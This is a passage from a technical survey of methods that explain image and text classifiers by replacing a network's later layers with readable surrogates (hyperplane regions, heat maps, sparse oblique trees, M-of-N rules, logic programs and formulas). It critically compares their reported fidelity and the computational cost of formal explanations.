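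Known guarantees for greedy methods are of limited help here. *Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (2019) states its guarantees in terms of the cost's curvature, which measures how much the cost of one item depends on which others have been chosen. According to *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013), curvature is 0 if costs simply add up and can be as high as 1. Fifty hyperplanes through the same cloud of images probably cut off many of the same dogs, which would put the curvature near 1, the unfavourable end. But 50 yes-or-no choices is a small problem for modern solvers, so an exact solution may well be feasible.

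### Agreement with the network on new images

One region covers only part of a class, so a full surrogate needs several. The patent application repeats the procedure with new seeds until the rules cover a required share of the images or their number reaches a maximum. When several rules cover a new image, they vote on its class. Bajaj and colleagues instead remove the examples a region covers and build the next region from the rest.

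Lam and colleagues tested ten regions per class on four image collections, with a separate VGG-19 for each. They sorted the reference images into clusters by their activations and built a region around the image nearest each cluster's centre. Where regions overlapped, the one that covered the most reference images decided the class. These are the results on 1,000 test images per collection that played no part in building the regions:

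| Images | Network's accuracy | Coverage | Fidelity on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats and dogs | 98.80% | 99.84% | 99.28% |
| male and female faces | 94.00% | 98.18% | 98.98% |
| retinal scans (four classes) | 97.50% | 99.88% | 98.44% |
| food and non-food | 98.50% | 99.68% | 98.54% |

If uncovered images count as disagreements, fidelity is still between 97.2% and 99.1%. So the selected regions match the network well on ordinary photographs, despite the doubts about individual hyperplanes. This is probably because the selection step checks each hyperplane against thousands of reference images and can leave out badly placed ones.

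On the food images, though, the true labels match the network's predictions 98.50% of the time, almost exactly as often as the regions do, so a perfect classifier built without reference to this network would have scored about as well.

The face images give much stronger evidence that the regions follow the network's own decisions, because the network makes more mistakes on them. It is wrong on 6% of these images, while the regions disagree with it on only about 1% of the images they cover. Even if the network were wrong on every uncovered image, the regions would still reproduce at least half of its errors.

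The tests don't include a linear readout at the same cut. Three of the four tasks have only two classes, and the cut comes well after the layer where linear readouts nearly matched VGG-19 in the tunnel experiments on small images. A single hyperplane, which is much simpler, might therefore have done about as well as twenty regions.

Lam and colleagues tried sampling 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 70 hyperplanes. Fidelity was low with very few and levelled off at around 50, so they used 50 throughout. A region that kept all 50 would contain about 5 million coefficients, too many to read directly.

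### Turning a hyperplane into a heat map

To make a region readable, Lam and colleagues convert its hyperplanes into heat maps, images that highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly matter most. They adapt Grad-CAM, an earlier method that weights each activation map by the average gradient of a class score and adds the maps together. For each hyperplane, they proceed as follows:

1. Flip the signs of W and β if necessary, so that the image lies on the positive side.
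2. For each activation map k, average the hyperplane's coefficients over all positions to get one channel weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero: heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖψᵏ(x)).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

They then average the heat maps of all the hyperplanes in the region. In the patent application, each hyperplane can also have its own heat map, labeled with the class that the hyperplane separates from the target.

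For example, suppose we have two 2-by-2 activation maps. The first has a 3 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its channel weight is 0.5. The second has a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and its channel weight is −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the top left corner highlighted.

The averaging in step 2 loses a lot of information, reducing 100,352 coefficients to 512 channel weights in VGG-19. A hyperplane might have coefficients of +1 on the left half of a map and −1 on the right half, which would make it sensitive to where a feature occurs. Those coefficients average to zero, so that map would disappear from the explanation. Two quite different hyperplanes can therefore produce the same heat map.

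To evaluate the heat maps, Lam and colleagues kept the 20% of pixels in each test image with the highest heat-map values and blacked out the rest. They measured the average drop, which is the average percentage fall in the predicted class's score (with rises counted as zero), and the average increase, which is the percentage of images whose score rose. Good heat maps should give a low average drop and a high average increase.

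| Images | Drop, regions | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, regions | Increase, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats and dogs | 2.00 | 2.30 | 3.72 | 30.72 | 32.90 |
| male and female faces | 12.70 | 23.01 | 23.88 | 6.12 | 4.40 |
| retinal scans | 12.57 | 35.34 | 14.12 | 27.54 | 22.02 |
| food and non-food | 8.08 | 9.22 | 10.44 | 26.66 | 23.34 |

The regions had the smallest drop on all four collections, but Grad-CAM had the larger increase on cats and dogs. Their advantage over Grad-CAM was large for faces and retinal scans and small elsewhere. Score-CAM, a related method that chooses its weights by measuring how the score changes when images are masked, came close to the regions on the retinal scans.

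These comparisons don't show how Grad-CAM performs in normal use. Grad-CAM usually computes new channel weights for each image, but here it had to reuse weights from a reference image with similar activations, because Lam and colleagues wanted explanations that carry over to many similar images. When they scored each heat map only on the image that produced it, Score-CAM had a slightly smaller drop than the regions on three of the four collections.

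The scores also can't show that a region is correct. They measure whether the highlighted pixels are enough to keep the class score high, and a heat map could score well even if its region disagreed with the network. In addition, a photograph that is 80% black is unlike anything in the network's training data.

Lam and colleagues also tried the explanations on 20 people with no knowledge of retinal disease. After a ten-minute tutorial, the participants judged whether each of 50 scans showed a healthy retina or a diabetic eye disease. They could see the predictions of a network that was 97% accurate, but the researchers told them it was 80% accurate. They then answered the same questions with the option of viewing heat maps and similar scans. People who used the explanations more often improved more.

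This is weak evidence that the explanations helped. Everyone first took the test without explanations, and no control group repeated it without them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. People who clicked on more explanations may also have been trying harder. Because the network was much better than participants had been told, anything that made them trust it more would have raised their scores.

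Bajaj and colleagues provide better evidence that the hyperplanes themselves are informative. Their networks classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. After selecting hyperplanes as above, they trained a small network to pick out a few connections in each graph. These connections alone should keep the graph inside its region, and removing them should push it out. They also trained a version without hyperplanes, using the class probabilities directly. Removing the connections chosen by the version with hyperplanes lowered the classifier's confidence more, and on most datasets that version's explanations also changed less when noise was added to the graphs.

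They also built a test with a known answer, in which each of three classes contained two small patterns and each pair of classes shared one. For a graph in class 1, the hyperplane between classes 1 and 2 led to the pattern that class 2 lacks, and the hyperplane between classes 1 and 3 led to the pattern that class 3 lacks. A single hyperplane can therefore explain why an example belongs to one class and not another, at least in an artificial case with clear-cut patterns.

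### Narrower regions from on/off states

A region that covers nearly all dogs gives little information about any particular dog. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) address this problem in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* by looking for regions whose images share a visual theme, such as legs or a person holding a stick, whether or not the images belong to the same class.

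They build the region from the on/off states of units after the cut, the same kind of condition that Gopinath and colleagues use:

1. Record which of these units are on and which are off for every image.
2. Find the images whose states differ from the target image's in the fewest places. Between five and ten images, including the target, usually work well.
3. Keep only the units that are in the same state for all of these images.
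4. From those, choose the 9 to 15 units whose states are most unusual among the remaining images.
5. Define the region as all images that match the target on every chosen unit.

For example, a unit that is on for the whole group but for only 10% of other images scores 0.9. A unit that is on for the whole group and for 70% of other images scores 0.3, so the algorithm chooses the first unit over the second. Choosing more units makes the region narrower.

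Chang and colleagues prove that this greedy selection is optimal. They can prove this because they chose an easier objective than Lam and colleagues did. Each unit's score is independent of the other units chosen, so picking the highest scores gives the highest total. But the objective doesn't directly count the unwanted images inside the region.

The method also avoids extending a hyperplane too far, provided the units are in the layer directly after the cut. Such a unit switches on when a weighted sum of the activations passes zero, so its boundary is a hyperplane everywhere. For units in later layers, the boundary can bend. In both cases, the boundary separates two states of a unit, not two classes.

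To compare methods, Chang and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, then checked whether the regions picked out individual breeds, which the networks had never been taught. They measured purity, the share of images in a group that are the same breed as the target. For VGG-19, their regions had a purity of 0.351, compared with 0.045 for those of Lam and colleagues. The dataset has 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds, so a random group from the right species would score about 0.05. By this measure, the wider regions of Lam and colleagues seem to capture little more than whether an image shows a dog or a cat.

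That result follows from what each method is designed to do. Lam and colleagues maximise the number of images covered, so a region that includes every breed meets their goal, but the rule then explains less about each image.

Much of the improvement in purity comes from comparing on/off states, and less from choosing the units. Simply taking the images with the most similar states gave a purity of 0.303, while taking those with the closest activation values gave 0.183. A method that represents a concept as a single direction in activation space reached 0.314 when given the same neighbours as examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which builds a region from examples with and without a concept such as stripes, scored only 0.022 in this test because its regions were very broad.

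Narrow regions can help explain a network's mistakes. Chang and colleagues studied an image of a French bulldog that a network had classified as a Saluki, a tall, slender breed. They compared the image's neighbours with images of actual French bulldogs, and the units that best separated the two groups responded to long legs. But such a region can't replace the tail, because knowing that an image falls inside it isn't enough to tell which class the network will choose. For example, the region for a person with a stick includes images from the classes "oboe" and "stage".

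## Fitting decision trees and rules to the activations

Unlike a region, which applies only to the images inside it, a decision tree assigns a class to every input, so one tree can replace the whole tail. Keeping the tree small is hard because an ordinary tree compares only one activation with a threshold at each node, while the evidence for a class is usually spread over many activations.

The toy network has this problem even with two activations. When the cut comes after its first hidden layer, the network predicts class 1 if a > 0.4b. A tree that tests one activation at a time has to approximate this sloping line with a staircase, and every step takes another node. An oblique tree, which can test weighted sums such as a − 0.4b, needs only one node.

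### Sparse oblique trees

Hada and colleagues fitted oblique trees to a VGG-16 network they had trained to sort 64-by-64-pixel photographs into 16 ImageNet classes, such as goldfish, school bus and coral reef. They cut the network after the last convolution, where it produces 8,192 activations. Each decision node divides the space of activations z with a hyperplane that has weights w and constant b. An image goes to the right branch if w·z + b is zero or more and to the left branch otherwise. The leaf it reaches gives its predicted class.

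The fitting procedure minimises

classification loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all the weights)

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a larger λ gives a tree that uses fewer activations. It also shrinks the tree, because a node whose weights are all zero sends every image down the same branch and is no longer needed.

Older algorithms such as CART choose their tests from the top of the tree downwards and never revisit them. Hada and colleagues instead use Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts with a full tree and keeps improving it:

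1. Build a complete tree of a chosen depth with random weights. For VGG-16, they used a depth of 6, which gives 127 nodes.
2. Label each leaf with the most common class among the training images that reach it.
3. At each decision node, check which branch currently gives the better classification for each image that arrives. Then fit a sparse linear classifier that sends images to their better branch.
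4. Work from the bottom of the tree to the top, and repeat. They made 40 passes.
5. Remove branches that no images reach, and merge subtrees whose images all belong to one class.

Finding the best test in step 3 is NP-hard, so the method approximates it with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. Nodes at the same depth never receive the same image, so a computer can fit them all at once.

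These are the results on 3,200 test images:

| Readout | Nodes | Activations used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16's own tail | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| oblique tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| oblique tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |
| linear, no penalty | – | 8,192 | 8.04% |

The 39-node tree doesn't use 83% of the activations and makes about 36 more mistakes than the network. A smaller tree that uses only 408 activations makes about 53 more mistakes than the 39-node tree. This smaller tree has 16 leaves, one for each class, so it can't shrink further without dropping a class.

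Even the small trees, whose diagrams fit on a page, are hard to read in full because each test is a long weighted sum of unnamed activations. The 39-node tree has 19 decision nodes, so its tests must combine at least 72 activations on average. For the 31-node tree, the average is at least 27.

The unpenalised linear readout makes only four or five more mistakes than the 39-node tree, so the tail at this cut does little that a linear map can't do. The tree's advantage appears when both have to be sparse, as a linear readout with a similar share of zero weights had an error of 9.84%.

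Hada and colleagues also tested LeNet5, a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. A 27-node tree fitted to its 800 activations had an error of 1.67%, nearly three times the network's 0.61%. The same algorithm applied directly to the pixels produced a 75-node tree with an error of 5.69%, so keeping the early layers made the tree both smaller and more accurate.

### Fitting to the labels or to the network

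Hada and colleagues present the tree as a mimic of the network, but they fitted it to the true labels. They argue that this is equivalent to using the network's predictions, because the network makes almost no mistakes on its training images. VGG-16's training error was 0.2%, or about 32 of 16,000 images, so its predictions are nearly identical to the true labels.

Such a training set contains hardly any of the network's mistakes, whichever targets one uses, so the tree gets almost no information about where the network goes wrong, although the network is wrong on nearly 7% of new images. Given their test errors, the tree and the network must agree on at least 85.3% of the test images and can agree on at most 98.9%. Colour-coded grids of the predictions suggest that the actual agreement is near the top of this range, but Hada and colleagues don't report it.

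A better approach would be to fit the tree to the network's predictions on images the network did not train on, much as TREPAN fits its tree to the network's predictions on generated inputs.

### Switching off activations in the real network

A tree could match the network's answers while relying on different activations from those the network uses. To check for this, Hada and colleagues used the 39-node tree to choose which activations to change inside VGG-16, then computed the output with the network's original tail. Interventions like this can be used to test explanations in general.

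The method relies on activations never being negative after a ReLU and on the constants b in the fitted trees being close to zero. Suppose a node tests 0.8u − 0.6v ≥ 0. Setting u to zero leaves −0.6v, so every image with v above zero fails the test and goes left. Adding a positive amount to v sends the images where v was zero left too. Making such changes at every node on the path to the "Siberian husky" leaf sends all images to that leaf, though the network may still classify some of them differently.

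They tried three kinds of change on all the training and test images:

- Sending every image to one chosen class worked for all 16 classes.
- Preventing the network from ever choosing a given class usually worked, though better for some classes than for others.
- Turning one class into its neighbour in the tree mostly worked, but a small share of the images ended up in a third class.

Only about 200 of the 8,192 activations were critical to each change. When Hada and colleagues instead chose the activations with the sparse linear readout or the CART tree, they could not make the network assign every image to a chosen class.

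This is better evidence than similar error rates, because it concerns the network's own behaviour. But the changes add activation as well as removing it, and the added amounts may have been large. Hada and colleagues plot the average activation in different groups of units for one image. The plot's scale ends at about 0.27 before the change and runs from 1.12 to 1.26 after it. Adding that much activation to the husky units might produce the answer "Siberian husky" even if the network doesn't normally depend on them.

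Another of their tests avoids this objection because it adds nothing. They set every activation that the tree does not use to zero, and the network's classifications stayed almost the same. So the 1,366 activations in the tree are nearly sufficient for the network too. Other sets may also be sufficient, since many activations could be redundant. Trees grown from five different random starts gave very similar results.

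Hada and colleagues also tested whether the tree would work as well on any 8,192 numbers containing the same information as the original activations. They multiplied the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes them without losing information. Without a penalty, the tree did exactly as well as before, because its weights can undo the mixing. With λ = 1, it used all 8,192 mixed activations. When they raised λ enough to make the tree sparse, it used 335 mixed activations and its error rose to 11.3%, compared with 9.56% for the tree that used 408 original activations. VGG-16's training had apparently produced small groups of units that matter for particular classes, which its architecture alone doesn't require.

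The 31-node tree also suggests that these units respond more to the background than to the object. One branch contains the warplane, airliner, school bus, fire engine and sports car. Another has the container ship, speedboat, killer whale, bald eagle and coral reef. Goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training images, are on their own. The network might therefore misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road, but Hada and colleagues didn't test such images.

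### Rules that count conditions

An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. For example, "2 of {X₁, X₂, not X₃}" is true when at least two of the three conditions hold. Such a rule works like a very simple unit that counts how many conditions hold and compares the total with a threshold. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) used these rules to describe single units in terms of the layer directly before them, and so measured how well simple rules work at each depth.

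An M-of-N rule predicts that a unit is on when at least M of N conditions on its inputs hold. To find such a rule, the method first turns every unit into a yes-or-no condition by setting a threshold on its activation. The threshold for the unit being explained is the one that gives the most information about the network's final answer, and the threshold for each input is the one that gives the most information about that unit. An input with a negative weight enters the rule as "not X". The method then ranks the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M for the top one, the top two and so on. This search is fast, but it can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

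Two quantities determine which rule wins. The error E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the network disagree about the unit's state. It is therefore a measure of infidelity, although Odense and d'Avila Garcez call its complement accuracy. The complexity is

C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(largest possible value of M × (N choose M))

where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M conditions out of N. If one writes the rule out using only "and" and "or", it has that many alternatives with M conditions each. Dividing by the logarithm of the largest possible value puts C(R) between 0 and 1. The search picks the rule with the lowest loss,

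L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

where a larger β favours simpler rules.

Their worked example is a unit in the first layer of a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. With 25 inputs, the largest possible value of M × (N choose M) is 67,603,900, which gives these complexities for the three rules they found:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | C(R) | E(R) |
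|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 5 × 1,287 = 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 13% |

The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are almost certainly fractions with a stray percent sign. It also gives an average error of "0.013%" for output-layer rules on handwritten digits, while its table lists an accuracy of 98.7% for such rules, which is an error of 1.3%. If the printed percentages were correct, the penalty would also be far too strong. With β = 0.1, a value used elsewhere in the paper, the 1-of-1 rule would always beat the other two.

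With the corrected errors, the 5-of-13 rule has the lowest loss of the three when β is below about 0.05, the 3-of-4 rule when β is between about 0.05 and about 0.63, and the 1-of-1 rule when β is higher. The 3-of-4 rule seems like a good compromise, since its description is far shorter than the 5-of-13 rule's and its fidelity is less than two points lower. But C(R) overstates how much simpler it is for a human reader, who can understand "at least 5 of these 13" without seeing all 1,287 alternatives.

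### Where simple rules work and where they fail

Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied this search to every layer of three networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 units and an output layer. At each layer, they fed the rules the real activations from the previous layer, so errors could not build up across layers.

In two of the networks, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Rules with as few as 3 of the 128 units often agreed with the network on more than 99% of inputs. The typical rule was somewhat larger and less accurate. With β = 0.1, output-layer rules for digits averaged 98.7% accuracy at a complexity of 0.06, about that of a 3-of-9 rule. The rules from similar networks averaged 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces.

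These figures are less impressive than they sound, because each rule only answers a yes-or-no question about one output unit. If the question amounts to "is this a 3?", always answering no would be right about 90% of the time. Errors also add up: if each of the ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong rule. The tail here is also only the last layer, which leaves the least for a readout to explain.

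The inner layers were much harder to fit. The 128-unit layer was the worst in both networks, and even the most complex rules left substantial errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs each matter too little to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. They take this as tentative evidence that rule extraction may be impractical for inner layers, but acknowledge that a more thorough search could do better. On small networks, they compared their method with CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rule lists. They describe the difference as marginal, but in one layer CORELS reached 93.4% and their method 90.3% at about the same complexity. Some of the error may therefore come from their search method.

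The activation function and training method also matter. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, allowed much simpler rules in the first three layers with little loss of accuracy. In the third network, the first three layers were trained to reconstruct images, without labels. Its inner layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any complexity was accurate for its output layer. The usual advice to cut late therefore depends on the network being trained end to end to classify.

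In a preliminary experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer with rules and tested 1,000 adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. The network misclassified all of them, while the rules classified 376 correctly. They see this as a possible defence. But it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 376 images, which makes them a less faithful explanation of the network on the inputs where someone would most want to know what went wrong.

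### Logic programs over whole activation maps

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses coarser conditions. It reduces each activation map to one bit, which is on if the sum of the map's absolute values is above that sum's average over the training images. VGG-16's last convolution has 512 kernels (filters), so each image becomes 512 bits. *ERIC* fits an ordinary decision tree to these bits and turns each path from root to leaf into a rule. After a person has named the kernels, one rule is "crowd and not grass, therefore street".

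People wouldn't define a street that way, but the rule works because the network only had to distinguish streets from desert and forest roads, where crowds are rare.

Townsend and colleagues built programs for ten tasks, each with three of five types of road scene. The best setting was a cut after the last convolution and a tree depth of 5. With this setting, each program had 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. Accuracy on the test images averaged about 88% for the networks and 78% for the programs. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.1 points for desert roads, forest roads and highways to 21.3 points for driveways, forest roads and streets.

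Even the 0.1-point gap in accuracy doesn't establish high fidelity. The network was right on 81.5% of the images and the program on 81.4%, so they could disagree on up to 37% of them.

Cutting at an earlier layer generally reduced both accuracy and fidelity, apart from a peak at the tenth convolution. Like the thirteenth, the tenth convolution feeds into a pooling layer, which shrinks each map by keeping the largest value in each small block. Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling before reducing the maps to bits may help.

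They also tried replacing several convolutional layers at once. A separate set of rules predicts each layer's kernels from those of the layer before, starting at the last layer and going back to the eighth convolution. Accuracy fell with each added layer. The program grew exponentially, even though they had made the trees stop branching much sooner to prevent this.

Accuracy is lost because each set of rules takes the previous set's mistakes as input. Suppose a rule has four conditions and earlier rules get each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Stopping at one layer avoids this, since the retained part of the network computes the conditions exactly.

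### Smaller programs, sometimes from retrained networks

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the one-bit kernels but replaced the tree with an algorithm that learns default rules and exceptions. A rule might classify an image as a bathroom if the bathtub kernel is on and the bed kernel is off, unless an exception, defined by separate rules, applies. Such a rule set can be shorter than a tree, which may have to repeat the same tests on several branches.

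They report higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC with much smaller rule sets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ERIC's code is proprietary and they had to take its results from earlier papers. They also used a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch in the 2020 experiments, so better kernels could account for some of the improvement.

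Fidelity and accuracy generally fell as the number of classes grew. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to each kernel having to represent more classes, so reducing it to a single bit loses more information. The results were poor on ten types of room, where the network was only 70% accurate. For that task, they fitted the rules only to the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. This probably makes the rules cleaner, but it leaves out the borderline cases where an explanation is most useful. The rules did better on 43 types of traffic sign, perhaps because signs have sharper edges.

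Retraining the network can also shorten the rules. Padalkar and colleagues used Elite BackProp, a training method that rewards a few kernels per class for responding strongly and penalises the rest. This made the rule sets much smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the filters to give nearly binary outputs, so that little is lost in converting them to bits. They report rule sets 53% smaller on average than with earlier methods, and an accuracy gap of about 3% between the rules and the network.

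Retraining makes sense for someone building a new classifier that needs to be readable. It is less useful for explaining a network already in use, because the rules describe the retrained network, which may reach its answers differently. The fidelity figures don't capture any such difference, because they measure how well the rules match the retrained network, not the original.

Padalkar and Gupta (2023) group similar kernels before extracting rules, which doesn't require retraining. Vision transformers have no filters that act as separate detectors. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) therefore add a linear layer and train its units to switch on for individual visual concepts. The rules refer to these added units, not to anything in the original transformer.

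### Formulas fitted to transformer embeddings

The readout can also be an algebraic formula. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) searched for formulas that classify text and images from the embeddings of three pretrained transformers, whose weights they kept fixed. An embedding is the list of numbers that such a network produces for an input, here between 768 and 1,152 numbers long.

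Khorshidi and colleagues used genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them. The formulas contain only constants, activations and the four arithmetic operations. Each class has its own formula, and the predicted class is the one whose formula gives the highest value. The search divides the activations into three to five groups, evolves a separate population of formulas for each group and adds up their outputs. After 30 runs, they chose the simplest result whose score on held-out data was within one standard error of the best.

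| Task | Classes | Activations used | Median formula size | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film review sentiment | 2 | 31 of 768 | 70 | 0.979 |
| newsgroup topics | 20 | 113 of 768 | 109 | 0.810 |
| handwritten digits | 10 | 17 of 1,024 | 15 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 76 of 1,024 | 164 | 0.991 |
| matching captions to photographs | 2 | 34 of 1,152 | 270 | 0.991 |

Formula size is the number of operations, activations and constants in one class's formula. The F₁ score combines the share of a class's members that the formulas find with the share of their answers for that class that are right. A perfect score is 1. The paper also gives total complexity scores, from 867 for digits to 46,881 for captions. These are much larger than the formula sizes suggest, apparently because they count the nested parts of a formula repeatedly.

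The formula for one of the digits is

d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − d₁₂ × d₉₀₁ / (d₆₁₈ + d₃₀₃ − 1.73)

where d₆₁₈ is activation number 618, and so on. It is far shorter than any of VGG-16's oblique trees, but nothing in it indicates what activation 618 represents. At the other extreme, a formula with 270 parts is too long to follow even if every activation has a name.

The transformers had no final layers for these tasks, so Khorshidi and colleagues fitted the formulas to the true labels rather than to the outputs of a tail. The scores therefore measure accuracy, not fidelity. One could use the same search to fit a network's own predictions at a cut, which would make the resulting formula a surrogate in the usual sense.

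For caption matching, the paper reports an F₁ of 0.991 and an AUC of 0.933, which can't both be right if they come from the same calculation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mismatched one. The test set has equal numbers of both, so a classifier with that F₁ must have an AUC of at least about 0.98. The results also include no linear readout of the same embeddings, so they don't show whether multiplying and dividing activations improved the classification.

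## Proving facts about the cut network and counting the cost

The fidelity figures so far, except those for the toy network, come from samples of inputs. A surrogate can agree with its network on a thousand test photographs and disagree on the next one. Where a mistake could cause a collision, engineers would rather have a proof, which covers every input in a stated region. The computation a proof requires depends heavily on the number of ReLU units involved, so cutting the network can make a proof feasible.

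### How linear regions multiply with depth

If we fix each ReLU in a network as on or off, the network becomes a linear function plus a constant. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, so it has at most 2ⁿ linear regions, a limit that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls trivial. Networks usually have fewer regions because no input produces some of the patterns. For example, only six of the toy network's 16 possible patterns occur. Its first layer divides the plane into four parts, and its second layer divides the part where a and b are both on into three.

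Depth can make the regions multiply. For inputs between 0 and 1, a layer of two units can compute

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, give 1,024 pieces. A single layer of 20 units can bend the graph at most 20 times, which gives 21. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes earlier proofs of the general result, that the maximum number of regions is exponentially larger for deep networks than for shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

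The number of inputs matters too. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound that grows like n^(pL) for a network with p inputs and L hidden layers of n units. ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that Gopinath and colleagues studied, uses networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the expression for each network is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Halving the depth to three layers reduces this to its square root, 50¹⁵, or about 3 × 10²⁵.

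These are worst cases, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and that exponential growth needs very special weights, like those in the example above. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports the number of regions in a plane through the origin and two training images, for networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. The count started at about n²/2 for n units. For 100 units that is 5,000 regions, compared with a limit of about 10³⁰ patterns.

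The full 784-pixel input space contains many more regions than a plane through it, though, and counting them all is feasible only for tiny networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counted them for digit networks with 22 hidden units, using a machine with 40 processors.

Most of VGG-19's parameters are in its fully connected layers, but nearly all of its ReLU units are in the convolutional layers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer sizes imply about 14.9 million ReLU units in the convolutional layers and only 8,192 in the fully connected ones. Cutting after the last convolution therefore removes 86% of the parameters but less than 0.1% of the units whose states an exact analysis has to consider, so proving facts about the cut network requires a much earlier cut.

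### How hard explanations are to compute

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer the same questions about different kinds of model. Their models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. Some of the questions concern sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever the other features are. For example, if a journal's automatic system rejects every paper that is over ten pages long and in a font smaller than 11 points, those two features together are a sufficient reason for rejecting such a paper.

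| Question about one input | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

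"Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Most computer scientists believe the other entries require more than polynomial time in the worst case.

Checking a sufficient reason is closest to proving a property of a network. One counterexample refutes it, but no known method can quickly rule out every counterexample. Finding a small sufficient reason is harder still, because it requires searching many sets of features and checking each one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete for continuous inputs and when the features outside the reason can vary only slightly.

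Guaranteeing only that the answer holds for most values of the other features doesn't make the worst case easier. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such explanations for neural networks is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine search with counting.

How hard it is to answer a question about a cut network depends on whether the question is about activations or inputs. Suppose the readout is a decision tree over on/off conditions, like the trees in *ERIC*. Given one image's conditions, a computer can quickly find the fewest that would have to change for the tree to give a different class. Finding the fewest pixels that would have to change also involves the retained part of the network, so the last column of the table applies.

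The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues returned to the question in the first row and measured how the difficulty grows when k is small. They proved that networks with 3t + 3 layers are easier to explain in this sense than networks with 9t + 27 layers, for every positive whole number t. The result depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes and applies to networks whose weights have few digits. When t = 1, the deeper network has 36 layers and the shallower one has 6, and the ratio falls from six towards three as t grows. The theorem therefore shows a benefit only if the cut removes more than two thirds of the layers.

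Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic about a particular network. Vidal and Ferry cite experiments in which leading solvers for one common type of optimisation problem became a thousand to a million times faster between the early 2000s and today, through better algorithms and hardware. A trained network may have structure that an algorithm can use. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for converting a network into a decision tree if the network's activations linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. The method needs access to those activations, and the fastest known algorithms that use only the network's outputs are slower.

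### On/off patterns that guarantee an answer

Lam and colleagues only tested their sampled hyperplanes on images. Gopinath and colleagues instead look for on/off patterns that provably guarantee an answer.

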